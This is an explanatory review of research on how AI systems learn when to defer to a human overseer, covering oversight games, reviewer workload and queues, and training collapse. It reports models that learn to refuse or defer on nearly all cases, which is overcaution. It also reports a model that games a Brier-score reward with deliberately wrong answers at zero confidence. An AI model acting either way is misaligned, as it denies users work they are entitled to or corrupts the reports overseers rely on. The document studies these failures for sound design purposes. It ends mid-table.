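Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, trained systems to defer without a bonus for deferring, using only penalties for unsafe actions and for asking. They left a pretrained agent unchanged and added a layer that decides whether its actions need oversight. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The AI player then chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, and the human player simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The proposed action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can substitute another action or shut the system down. The Off-Switch Game is a special case with one decision and a human who always oversees.

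The human cannot override the AI when it plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate the AI's incentive to defer, since safety then depends on the AI choosing to ask.

The AI and the human receive the same reward. It subtracts a large penalty if the executed action is unsafe (50 in the gridworld experiment) and small penalties if the AI asks and if the human oversees (0.1 each). With these values, and ignoring later steps, asking and overseeing raise the expected reward only if together they cut the chance of an unsafe action by more than 0.4 percentage points (0.2/50). An AI whose risk fell below that level would stop asking, because the reward includes no term for oversight itself.

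The main theorem also covers players with different rewards, under two assumptions. First, the interaction must be a Markov potential game. In such a game, each player's value is the sum of a shared function and a term that depends only on the other player's policy. So when a player changes its own policy, its value and the shared function change by the same amount.

The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's remainder does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. Under both assumptions, if such a switch at one step benefits the AI, it cannot harm the human.

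The ask-burden assumption excludes an overseer who gains from being asked, and the finance officer may be such an overseer. Suppose that paying an invoice without asking raises the shared function by 0.1 because it saves the ask cost, but lowers the officer's remainder by 0.3 because she wanted to approve the payment. The AI gains 0.1, while the officer loses 0.2 overall. A designer could satisfy the assumption by including her interest in approving payments in the shared reward, since the remainders are zero when both players have identical rewards. But this adds an oversight bonus, whose size is difficult to set.

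Overman and Bayati also prove a looser guarantee for players whose private rewards differ slightly from a common one. If each private difference is at most κ per step and the discount factor is γ (the weight on each later step relative to the one before), a switch to playing that benefits the AI leaves the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). They tested this case with κ = 0.5. With the discount factor of 0.99 they used to train the base agent, the limit is 200, four times the penalty for an unsafe action, so the guarantee gives the human very little protection.

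### Two experiments

The first experiment used a gridworld of 10 by 12 squares. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along efficient corridors, then blocked the corridors with three areas of lava, which the agent had never encountered. Without oversight, the agent walked through all three. The simulated human could recognise lava but did not know where the goal was, and corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move.

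Over training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate at which the players intervened fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The agent still reached the goal. The overseer was worse at the task than the agent and contributed only an ability to spot danger, so h in the inequality has to describe how well she handles the risk in question, which may be quite different from her skill at the whole job.

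In one variant, only the AI was penalized for asking (0.05), and only the human was penalized for overseeing (0.5). Violations again reached zero. The AI asked at about 40% of steps while the human oversaw at about 32%, so at least one in five requests went unreviewed. When the penalty for asking leaves out most of the overseer's burden, the AI makes more requests than she is willing to review.

The second experiment used language models and ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. Overman and Bayati had Claude Opus 4.5 convert ToolEmu's 144 scenarios into small decision problems of about ten steps, about two of them risky. They then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, one to act as the AI and one as the human, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30.

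Across ten training runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. By the end, the AI asked at about 99% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, though in one run the rate for safe steps was 19.3%. Much of the improvement came from asking fewer needless questions. Early in training, the AI already asked at around 85% of risky steps, but also at 40–50% of safe ones.

Overman and Bayati deduct 3 points for asking and 3 for overseeing, values they chose to make selective asking the best policy. In one scenario, a user wants a smart lock to admit tonight's party guests but doesn't specify which invitation email counts or when access should end. They value selective asking at about +21, never asking at −32 and always asking at about −18. The +21 seems to leave out the deductions for asking and overseeing. If every overseen step loses 6 points, as in their figure for always asking, selective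 asking is worth between 10 and 13, which is still the highest of the three.

On the smart-lock figures, selective asking would also have been best at any other price above zero and below about 30 points per overseen step, because going ahead at a risky step carried a 70–95% chance of a violation and the other steps carried none. The experiment had no cases like a payment with a 3% chance of fraud, where the price matters. At very low prices, however, selective asking has only a small advantage over always asking. At 0.2 points per overseen step, the advantage would be less than one point, which may be too weak a signal to train on.

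The overseer was also a trained policy rather than a person. It shared the AI's reward, never got tired, and made any risky step safe by overseeing it when the AI asked. The designers had to specify the unsafe actions in advance, and the description of a risky step could point to the problem, for example by mentioning that the user had given no end time. The results show that two models can learn to coordinate over known risks at a given deferral price. They don't show whether a human overseer would respond as reliably, or what happens with a danger the designers didn't list.

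*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows in theory how much depends on the human's response. In its example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to fail. Carrying on would lose its operator 840 points, and asking loses 100. The robot does not know whether this operator minds such damage enough to intervene. If an operator who minds would stop the robot when asked, asking is worthwhile when the robot puts the chance that she minds above 100/840, or about 0.12.

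But the operator cannot see the bracket. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30% and values a safe retrieval at 430, so she expects to gain 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from going ahead. If she does not treat the robot's question as a warning, she will approve. Asking then achieves nothing, so a robot that anticipates her approval goes ahead without asking. Tong suggests making requests credible, or rare enough to be informative. If an assistant defers on everything, the officer learns nothing about an invoice from the fact that it was deferred. Her accuracy h may then fall as the number of deferrals rises, although the inequality treats h as fixed.

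### Limited attention

The ask cost c is not really constant either. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that learning to defer, which uses a constant penalty and decides case by case, doesn't account for how many cases people can handle. In their example, fraud detection for online purchases, analysts review only a small share of cases, such as 5%.

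Suppose the officer can review 50 of the day's 1,000 invoices, and c = 0.25, so the assistant defers when its chance of being right is below 0.75. On a quiet day, the assistant defers only 20 invoices. The officer has time for 30 more, and could have improved some of the decisions where the assistant's chance of being right was 0.78. On a busy day, the assistant defers 120, and 70 of them have to wait.

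It would be better to set the ask cost to the value of the review that one more deferral would displace. With λ = 4 and h = 0.8, a review is worth 5 × (0.8 − q) before costs. The company could rank the day's invoices by this amount and send her the top 50. If the assistant has a 60% chance of being right on the fiftieth, that review is worth 1.0, so the ask cost that day should be about 1.0. On the quiet day it would be close to zero.

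If one analyst on a review team is better than her colleagues at everything, learning to defer sends her every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, 2023), a summary of the earlier paper, explains that assigning cases one at a time uses up her capacity on the first to arrive instead of saving it for the hardest. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore assigns cases jointly within each reviewer's workload limit. Its experiments are on fraud detection, with synthetic expert decisions.

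Joint assignment suits a daily batch, but a system that handles cases as they arrive has to account for how each deferral lengthens the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) makes this point about online platforms, where both the flow of posts and the capacity to review them change over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a marginal cost of deferral, M, for a language model backed by human experts. M is the immediate cost of a review plus the expected extra cost of a longer queue. The model should defer when its chance of being right is below 1 − M/L, where L is the cost of an error. This threshold assumes the experts are always right. For a fallible officer, the inequality gives a threshold of h − M/(1 + λ).

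Under their formula for clearing a queue, the price of a deferral can rise quickly as the queue grows. Suppose a waiting invoice costs 0.01 per period, the officer has an even chance of finishing one in each period, and no more arrive. Adding an invoice to a queue of n then costs 0.02 × (n + 1) in waiting. This is 0.02 when her queue is empty, 0.5 when it holds 24 invoices and 2.0 when it holds 99. If λ = 4 and h = 0.8, and we ignore the cost of her own time, the assistant's thresholds at these queue lengths are about 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40.

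Saketos and colleagues tested their method with a small Qwen model on medical exam questions. Taking account of the queue brought no benefit when the experts answered each deferred question before the next round, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they worked more slowly.

Their work also suggests a reason to defer that has nothing to do with the case at hand. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it defers. If it overestimates its accuracy on some type of question, it stops deferring on that type and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough expert reviews have come in. The effect is like an oversight bonus that grows with uncertainty about the system's accuracy. This justifies some of the reviews that the officer wants because she doubts the assistant's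 99% record, but the justification weakens as evidence builds up.

No price can make up for too little capacity. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a mainly theoretical paper, derives the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach a quality target:

(target − raw accuracy) / ((1 − raw accuracy) × share of errors the reviewer catches).

Suppose an assistant processes invoices with 99% accuracy, and an officer catches 80% of the errors in the invoices she reviews. To raise accuracy to 99.5%, she would have to review 62.5% of all invoices if the ones she reviewed were no more likely than the rest to contain errors. If she can review only 5%, she can reach the target only if the assistant passes her invoices that are far more likely than average to contain its mistakes.

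Raising the ask cost as the queue grows can also undo a bonus for reserved decisions. With b = 2 and a backlog of 99 invoices, the ask cost reaches 2.0 and cancels the bonus, and a 99% accurate assistant starts deciding the large payments itself because the officer is busy. To prevent this, the bonus would have to exceed the ceiling of 1.0 plus the highest ask cost the queue can produce, a total of 3.0 here. Even a bonus that large fails if the queue has a maximum length. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system cannot defer when the queue is full, so the language model's answer goes out unreviewed. That may be acceptable for a routine invoice, but a reserved payment should wait until the officer is free.

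## Preventing collapse when deferring is one of the actions

Even when the penalty for deferring makes selective deferral the best policy, training can fail to find that policy. Researchers have trained language models on rewards that favour answering some questions and abstaining on others, and some models learned to abstain on nearly all of them. The payment assistant could collapse into always deferring in the same way.

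These experiments train models to abstain, which always scores 0, rather than to defer to a person. The results are still relevant to deferral because training responds only to the reward for each choice. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) treats the reward for abstaining as the value of the fallback, which may be a human expert. For the finance officer, that value is (1 + λ)h − λ + b − c, as in the last section. If λ = 4, the officer is right 80% of the time (h = 0.8), and there is no bonus (b = 0) or ask cost (c = 0), the value is exactly 0, the same as the reward for abstaining in the experiments.

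If the officer is right 95% of the time, deferring earns an average reward of 0.75. Always deferring then earns more than always answering unless the assistant's average accuracy is above 95%. A more accurate officer or a larger bonus makes collapse more likely, and a larger penalty for asking makes it less likely. The experiments can't show how a real officer's mistakes, fatigue or growing queue would affect training.

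### How hard cases stop the model answering easy ones

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for collapse: answering every case must lose reward on average, the cases must share the parameters that govern whether the model answers, and the model must sample abstention as an action during training. In the models the paper analyses mathematically, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

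Suppose λ = 4 and the assistant trains on 1,000 invoices. It has a 60% chance of being right on each of 700 hard invoices and a 95% chance on each of 300 easy ones. Answering earns −1 on average for a hard invoice and +0.75 for an easy one.

| Policy | Average reward per invoice |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −0.475 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy invoices | +0.225 |

Che and colleagues prove that training would bring the assistant close to the best policy if it could adjust its chance of answering separately for each invoice. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every invoice, and some of them raise or lower the chance of answering on all invoices at once. The 700 hard invoices push these parameters towards not answering more strongly than the 300 easy ones push them towards answering, so the chance of answering falls on both kinds.

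To become selective, the assistant has to give more weight to an internal confidence signal that separates easy invoices from hard ones. In the analysed models, this signal always lies between 0 and 1, and its weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. The assistant's general inclination collapses long before it learns to treat the two kinds of invoice differently enough.

By then the easy invoices have lost most of their influence. Let p be the chance of answering an invoice and m = (1 + λ)q − λ the average reward for answering it. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, v = ln(p/(1 − p)). The expected reward is p × m, and its gradient, the rate at which it changes with v, is

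p(1 − p) × m.

The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001. An easy invoice still has m = +0.75, but the assistant so rarely answers it that training produces almost no evidence that answering is better.

### Why the KL penalty does not help

Developers usually add a penalty to stop a model drifting too far from the one they started with. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the original model answered most questions, this penalty should pull the trained model back toward answering.

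Che and colleagues show that the pull contains the same vanishing factor. Its size is

p(1 − p) × β(v₀ − v),

where v₀ is the original model's log-odds of answering. The table gives both forces for a hard invoice with m = −1, β = 0.01 and an original model that answers 88% of the time.

| Chance of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −0.106 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.005 |
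| 0.01 | −0.0099 | +0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | −0.0001 | +0.00001 |

The two forces balance only when the chance of answering has fallen below 10⁻⁴². Abstaining on everything also incurs a limited KL penalty, because the original model abstained 12% of the time. In the example with 1,000 invoices, total abstention is worse than the original policy only if β exceeds about 0.2. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

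A bonus for randomness in the model's choices, another common safeguard, fades in the same way. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the trained one, would keep the pull from fading. But for the invoice in the table, the answering rate would still fall to about 0.9%, losing nearly all the coverage.

The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward goes up. In the example, it rises from about −0.4 toward 0, and its distance from 0 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, which looks like steady progress. A developer who tracks coverage as well as reward would notice the collapse at once.

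Part of this was already known. Mei and colleagues analysed in 2020 how slowly such policies learn when the best action is rare, and Razin and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning stalls on inputs where rewards barely vary. Che and colleagues add that the KL penalty fails at the same point as the reward.

The factor p(1 − p) is just as small when the assistant answers almost everything, which could be a problem for reserved decisions. In the earlier scheme, with a bonus of 2 on 20 of 1,000 invoices, answering beats deferring by 1.2 on the 980 ordinary invoices, and deferring beats answering by 0.8 on the 20 reserved ones. Training therefore pushes the assistant toward answering in general, and it might defer on reserved payments too rarely to earn the bonus. The danger is probably smaller here, since a large amount is easier to recognise than a doubtful invoice. Training on extra reserved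 payments, or starting from a model that already defers on them, would reduce it further.

### The collapse in two language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on short factual questions. They mixed questions it usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost reward on average. The model had to begin each response with a token for either answering or refusing, so they could read its exact probability of answering.

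They then tracked 500 held-out questions of a kind the model usually got right. In all three training runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. The model had not lost the ability to answer correctly, since it was still right 94–97% of the time when they forced it to answer.

A control run used the same questions, random draws and KL penalty, but left out the reward from the hard questions. The median chance of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000 at every check. The reward from the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the gradient from the reward measured 0 and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step.

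A single run of the larger Qwen2.5-7B eventually recovered in part. Even before training, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to abstain. It still collapsed by step 10, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it began answering again. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still abstained on many questions it could have answered. Its control run was answering nearly everything after little more than ten steps.

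The theory allows for this kind of escape because the model still slowly learns to separate easy cases from hard ones. But few developers would keep training a model for 6,000 steps while it refuses everything.

Che and colleagues built their mixtures to satisfy the conditions for collapse, used one model family, and did not test refusals in free text. Ordinary training data meets the first condition more often when λ is high, because answering everything loses reward whenever average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ). They note that at least 33 public models scored below zero with λ = 1 on AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark of factual questions. A payment assistant with 98% accuracy does not meet this condition at λ = 4 but does at λ = 99, where answering everything earns an average of −1 per invoice. A training set with many suspicious invoices would also lower average accuracy, so a smaller λ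 would be enough to meet the condition.

### Group normalisation and the price of deferring

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model produces a group of responses, and the algorithm compares them with each other. Each response gets an advantage,

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation (group normalisation) keeps the adjustments similar in size across questions.

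It also changes the penalty for errors. Suppose the model produces eight responses, seven of them abstentions and one a wrong answer. The rewards are seven zeros and −λ, so the average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is √7 × λ/8. The wrong answer is 7λ/8 below the average, and its advantage is

−(7λ/8) / (√7 × λ/8) = −√7, or about −2.65.

A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +√7. Once abstention dominates, λ cancels out, so training penalizes every error as if λ were 1, and the threshold for answering moves from λ/(1 + λ) to one half.

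If the assistant has a 60% chance of getting an invoice right and λ = 4, answering loses 1 point on average, so it should abstain. But under group normalisation, the only answer in a group gets an average advantage of 0.6 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65 = +0.53, so training pushes the assistant to answer. As it answers more often, groups start to contain several answers, λ affects the advantages again, and training pushes it back towards abstaining. The answering rate on such invoices settles near one in eight because each group has eight samples, not because the company chose that rate.

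For deferral, the same cancellation would make the size of the penalty for deferring mostly irrelevant. Suppose training replays one recorded decision by the officer for each invoice, so that all seven deferrals in a group score the same. Then all that matters is whether the lone answer scores higher or lower than the deferrals. Suppose also that the assistant is right 60% of the time and the officer 80%, with independent errors. With any penalty smaller than the gap in score between a right and a wrong decision, the answer scores lower only when the assistant is wrong and the officer is right, so it scores higher 68% of the time. With a tiny net bonus for deferring instead, the answer scores higher only when the assistant is right and the officer is wrong, which is 12% of the time. A penalty of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as one of 0.25, and moving from a small penalty to a small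 bonus reverses the direction of training.

The collapse can happen without normalisation. The 1.5B model collapsed under an algorithm that compares each reward with the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues find that normalisation mainly speeds up the early fall in the answering rate and then, once answers are rarer than about one per group, removes the effect of λ. They confirmed both effects by training a four-parameter rule for answering or abstaining on top of a frozen language model. When they raised the group size from 64 to 256, the answering rate at which λ stopped mattering fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

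Some systems discard any group whose responses all scored the same and sample again until they find a mixed one. This removes groups of eight abstentions, which carry no training signal, but it does not prevent collapse. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the reward's average push per generated response unchanged, so the model collapses after generating the same number of responses. It also weakens the KL penalty, by a factor of about 125 when groups contain eight samples and the model answers one time in a thousand. Dropping the division by the standard deviation is worth doing because it restores the intended λ, but the 1.5B run shows that this is not enough to stop the collapse.

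### Rewarding abstention only on unsolved questions

*KARL* traces the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't change these advantages as long as it stays above the reward for a wrong answer, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Early in training, these groups outnumbered the other mixed groups that contained abstentions. With the ternary reward at λ = 1 and a batch size of 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

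This account fits Che and colleagues' first condition. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38.7% of the NaturalQuestions set correctly and 55.3% wrongly, so its answers lost about 0.17 points per question at λ = 1.

To prevent collapse, *KARL* makes the reward depend on whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one response in the group is correct, the question counts as solvable, so correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If no response is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

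Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the new reward, and the other half give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In that other half, a group of only wrong answers and abstentions doesn't push the model toward abstaining, and the model improves its accuracy. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, with the last column calculated from the others.

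| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.23 |
| New reward from the start | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 0.22 |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% | 0.19 |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.26 |

The two-stage model answers more questions correctly than the ternary one but makes more mistakes. Its advantage disappears once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 1.5 times the reward for a correct one, which is a low threshold for payments. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scores below the ternary model even at λ = 1, averaging 0.02 against 0.07, although the ternary model abstained on 83% of questions. *KARL* reports a clear win for the two-stage model on both underlying models because it uses a reliability score that gives more credit for answering.

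Without the first stage, the new reward gives results close to those of the ternary reward, so most of the improvement comes from letting the model learn to answer before it learns to abstain. The mixture in the first stage also matters, because when that stage used only the simpler reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again.

The test for a solvable question is also very loose. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, eight attempts contain at least one correct answer with probability

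1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57.

The rule therefore penalises abstaining 57% of the time on a question that the model gets wrong in nine attempts out of ten. If one of the eight responses is the abstention, seven attempts remain and the figure is 52%. At 10% accuracy, abstaining still earns a higher average reward than guessing (−0.04 against −0.8). But when the other seven responses are all attempts, answering becomes the better choice at an accuracy of about 20%, compared with 50% under the ternary reward. Sampling sixteen responses would lower this threshold to about 13%. The rule has no error-penalty setting, so a company cannot use it to require 80% or 99% confidence.

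A model can earn the highest available score on every question by always abstaining. It then never produces a correct response, so every question counts as unsolvable and every abstention earns +1. The first stage steers training away from this degenerate policy, but the reward does not rule it out.

For deference, the method has the opposite fault. An assistant that is right 99% of the time will almost always produce a correct response in eight attempts, so it would lose a point for nearly every deferral, even when the payment is reserved for the officer. The company would have to exclude reserved payments from this scheme and reward deferral on them separately.

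### Changing the advantage of abstaining

*TIAR* keeps the ternary reward with λ = 1 and adjusts the advantages after normalisation. For each question, it adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were correct. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded.

In a group with four abstentions, three correct answers and one wrong one, each abstention normally gets an advantage of −0.38. Three quarters of the attempts were correct, so the adjustment is −0.5 and the new advantage is −0.88. With one correct answer and three wrong ones, the advantage rises from +0.38 to +0.88. Training therefore discourages abstention more strongly on questions that the model can answer and encourages it more strongly on the rest.

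Putting 1 − 2p̂ directly into the reward would be simpler, but it changes the group's average and standard deviation, which weakens the signal from the rare correct answers to hard questions. In a test, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%, while the abstention score rose by only 0.15 points.

The main evaluation used AbstentionBench, which tests whether models abstain when they should. The adjusted method beat the plain ternary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, and this result comes from a single random seed and 20 training steps. Reducing the adjustment to 0.3 times its normal size made both accuracy and abstention collapse, but removing it entirely did not, which suggests that results may vary widely between runs.

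The adjustment would not prevent the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. If seven responses abstain and the eighth is wrong, the advantage of each abstention rises from 0.38 to 1.38, so training moves toward abstention faster. If all eight abstain, there is no attempt to measure, so *TIAR* changes nothing. It could speed up recovery on questions that the model usually gets right, but it would probably worsen the collapse on a training set of mostly hard questions. It also discourages a reliable assistant from deferring on reserved payments, for the same reason that the reward in *KARL* does.

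### Why other training runs stayed selective

In 2025, Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced TruthRL, which combines GRPO with the ternary reward at λ = 1, and reported fewer false answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because at λ = 1 the designed penalty is already 1, so the distortion from normalisation does not change the threshold. The training data may also have been easy enough that answering everything did not lose reward, for instance because the model could consult retrieved documents.

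*KARL* repeated TruthRL's method, and its results complicate this explanation. Answering every question lost reward on average on NaturalQuestions, yet the Llama run in the table ended with 53.6% abstention, not 100%. With the same reward, the run with a batch size of 64 collapsed completely. Collapse is therefore possible but not guaranteed when answering everything loses reward on average, and ordinary training settings such as batch size can determine whether it happens.

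Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested the widest range of penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy*, using a version of the ternary reward they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who is lying, with the penalty λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. At λ = 1, the model abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones, and its overall error rate fell from 15% to below 2%.

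At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose sharply to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. On hard puzzles, it stayed above 95%. At λ = 20, the main text describes a collapse to universal abstention, but an appendix caption describes only reduced coverage.

These results fit Che and colleagues' first condition fairly well. The model trained with no error penalty earned 0.837 per puzzle when errors were free and −2.36 at λ = 20, which implies that it got about 16% wrong. Answering everything at that accuracy would earn 0.04 at λ = 5 and −0.76 at λ = 10. The temporary collapse appears just where answering everything starts to earn negative reward. The comparison is rough, since the model was much less accurate at the start of training. Many of its early responses also ran past the length limit, which carried a penalty of half of λ, and a short "I don't know" avoided that penalty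 too.

It is unclear why the λ = 10 model recovered within a few hundred steps when the 7B model took more than 6,000. The puzzle model reasoned at length before it chose to abstain, so it may have been better able to tell easy cases from hard ones than a model that must decide with its first token. It was also learning to solve the easy puzzles, which made answering them more rewarding. Mohamadi and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs and did not divide by the standard deviation, so the runs don't test those parts of the theory.

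They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, after a 20-step warm-up that taught the answer format. With no error penalty, the model got 88.5% right and 11.4% wrong. With an error penalty of λ = 10, answering every problem at that accuracy would earn an average reward of −0.26, but the model trained with this penalty still answered selectively, getting 62.9% right and 2.75% wrong and abstaining on 34.4%. This is further evidence that training does not necessarily collapse when always answering would earn a negative average reward.

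In the same study, Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether one model can respond to a changing penalty by varying λ from question to question and stating its value in the prompt. The model's abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across models that were each trained on one penalty. If the penalty for asking rises with the officer's queue, an assistant told that the officer is busy may therefore adjust its deferrals much less than the penalty implies it should.

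Mohamadi and colleagues worked around this by using several models in sequence. The most cautious model gets each problem first, and whatever it abstains on goes to the next most cautious. On MATH, models trained with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 together answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, and left 4.6% unanswered. With similar figures on invoices, the officer would review 46 of every 1,000, but she would never see the 69 that were decided wrongly.

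Asking the same model again after it abstains carries more risk. On the puzzles, allowing up to 64 tries cut abstention from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Wrong answers also rose, from about 3% to 7%, so roughly one in five of the extra answers was wrong. Rerunning the company's payment assistant until it stopped asking for help would have much the same effect as removing the officer.

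### Deferring without training the action

A developer can also leave deferral out of the assistant's actions in training and add it at deployment. Davidov and colleagues train a small network on a language model's internal activations to estimate, as the model works, the probability that its final answer will be correct. When the estimate drops below the value of the fallback, the model stops and hands the problem to the fallback. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of using the officer as the fallback is h − c/(1 + λ), the threshold from the last section.

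They tested the rule on OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems on which the small model Phi-3 was right only 16% of the time. When the rule let Phi-3 answer a tenth of the problems, it got 64% of them right, compared with 34% for the rival methods. The language model never trains on the choice to hand over, so it cannot learn to hand over every time. A poor estimate can still send the wrong cases to the officer, but she can change the threshold without retraining the model. Che and colleagues propose a remedy that also takes abstention out of training, by having the model report its confidence with every answer.

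## Replacing the defer action with a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose a design in which the payment assistant decides every invoice in training and adds a confidence report, its stated probability of being right. The reward depends on both the decision and the report. Deferral begins only when the assistant is in use, when a separate program sends the officer any invoice whose reported confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a decision reported with 0.9 confidence takes effect, and one reported with 0.6 goes to the officer.

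The company can change the threshold without retraining the assistant, as with the rule that Davidov and colleagues tested. For example, the program can apply a threshold of 0.70 instead of 0.80 when 24 invoices are waiting. By contrast, the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained to abstain responded only weakly to a penalty stated in its prompt.

### Why the reports do not collapse

The assistant never defers in training, so the reward cannot reinforce deferring. But the assistant could still learn to report zero confidence on every invoice, which would have the same effect in use as always deferring, so the scoring has to prevent that.

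Che and colleagues use the Brier score, which is 1 minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. (Researchers often quote the squared gap alone, in which case lower is better.) An assistant that reports r earns 1 − (1 − r)² if it is right and 1 − r² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is q, its expected score is

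1 − q(1 − q) − (q − r)².

The last term is zero when r = q, so the assistant does best by reporting its true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

The expected score changes with the report r at a rate of 2(q − r). If the report on an easy invoice with q = 0.95 has dropped to 0.01, the rate is 1.88, which is a strong push upward. Under the ternary reward, an assistant that answered the same invoice one time in ten thousand got a push of less than 0.0001. A KL penalty on the report also helps, because its pull grows without limit as the report approaches 0 or 1.

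Hard invoices can still lower the reports on easy ones, but only as far as the average accuracy. In the earlier mix of 700 invoices at 60% and 300 at 95%, an assistant that couldn't tell them apart would report 0.705 on all of them. With a threshold of 0.8, the program would send every invoice to the officer. But training would keep raising the reports on easy invoices and lowering those on hard ones until they separated. Che and colleagues note that the parameters that compute the confidence signal can still get stuck, although no single vanishing factor multiplies every part of the gradient.

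In their simulations with λ = 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of cases. The confidence design produced a policy that answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best policy's score. The ternary reward produced a policy that answered none.

Scoring needs to distinguish between reports across the full range, even though the program only checks whether a report is below the threshold and, if so, sends the invoice to the officer. When Che and colleagues simulated scoring all reports below the threshold alike, the reports moved to the threshold, and the results in use were never better and sometimes worse.

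### Why the Brier score alone is not enough

Suppose the assistant also has to enter an account code for each invoice and has a 30% chance of picking the right one. If it reports 0.3, its expected Brier score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.79.

If the assistant enters a code that it knows is wrong and reports 0 confidence, it is guaranteed a score of 1.00. An honest attempt with a 90% chance of being right scores only 0.91 on average. This trick is harder when the choice is between paying and refusing, because an assistant that doesn't know the right decision can't be sure of making the wrong one. But if the scoring program counts a blank as wrong, the assistant can still guarantee a wrong answer by leaving the decision blank.

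In use, all these decisions would come with a confidence report of 0, so the program would pass every invoice to the officer. This would be always-defer collapse again, now caused by deliberately bad answers.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model further on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy on HotpotQA, a reading test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, fell from 63% to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect.

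The remedy is to pay extra for being right. Che and colleagues add a reward of α for a correct decision to the Brier score. An honest assistant then expects

αq + 1 − q(1 − q),

while a deliberately wrong one still gets 1. The difference is q(α − 1 + q), so an honest attempt pays whenever q is above 1 − α.

| α | Honest attempt at q = 0.3 | Honest attempt at q = 0.9 | Deliberately wrong, reporting 0 | Giving up pays when |
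|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.00 | q is below 1 |
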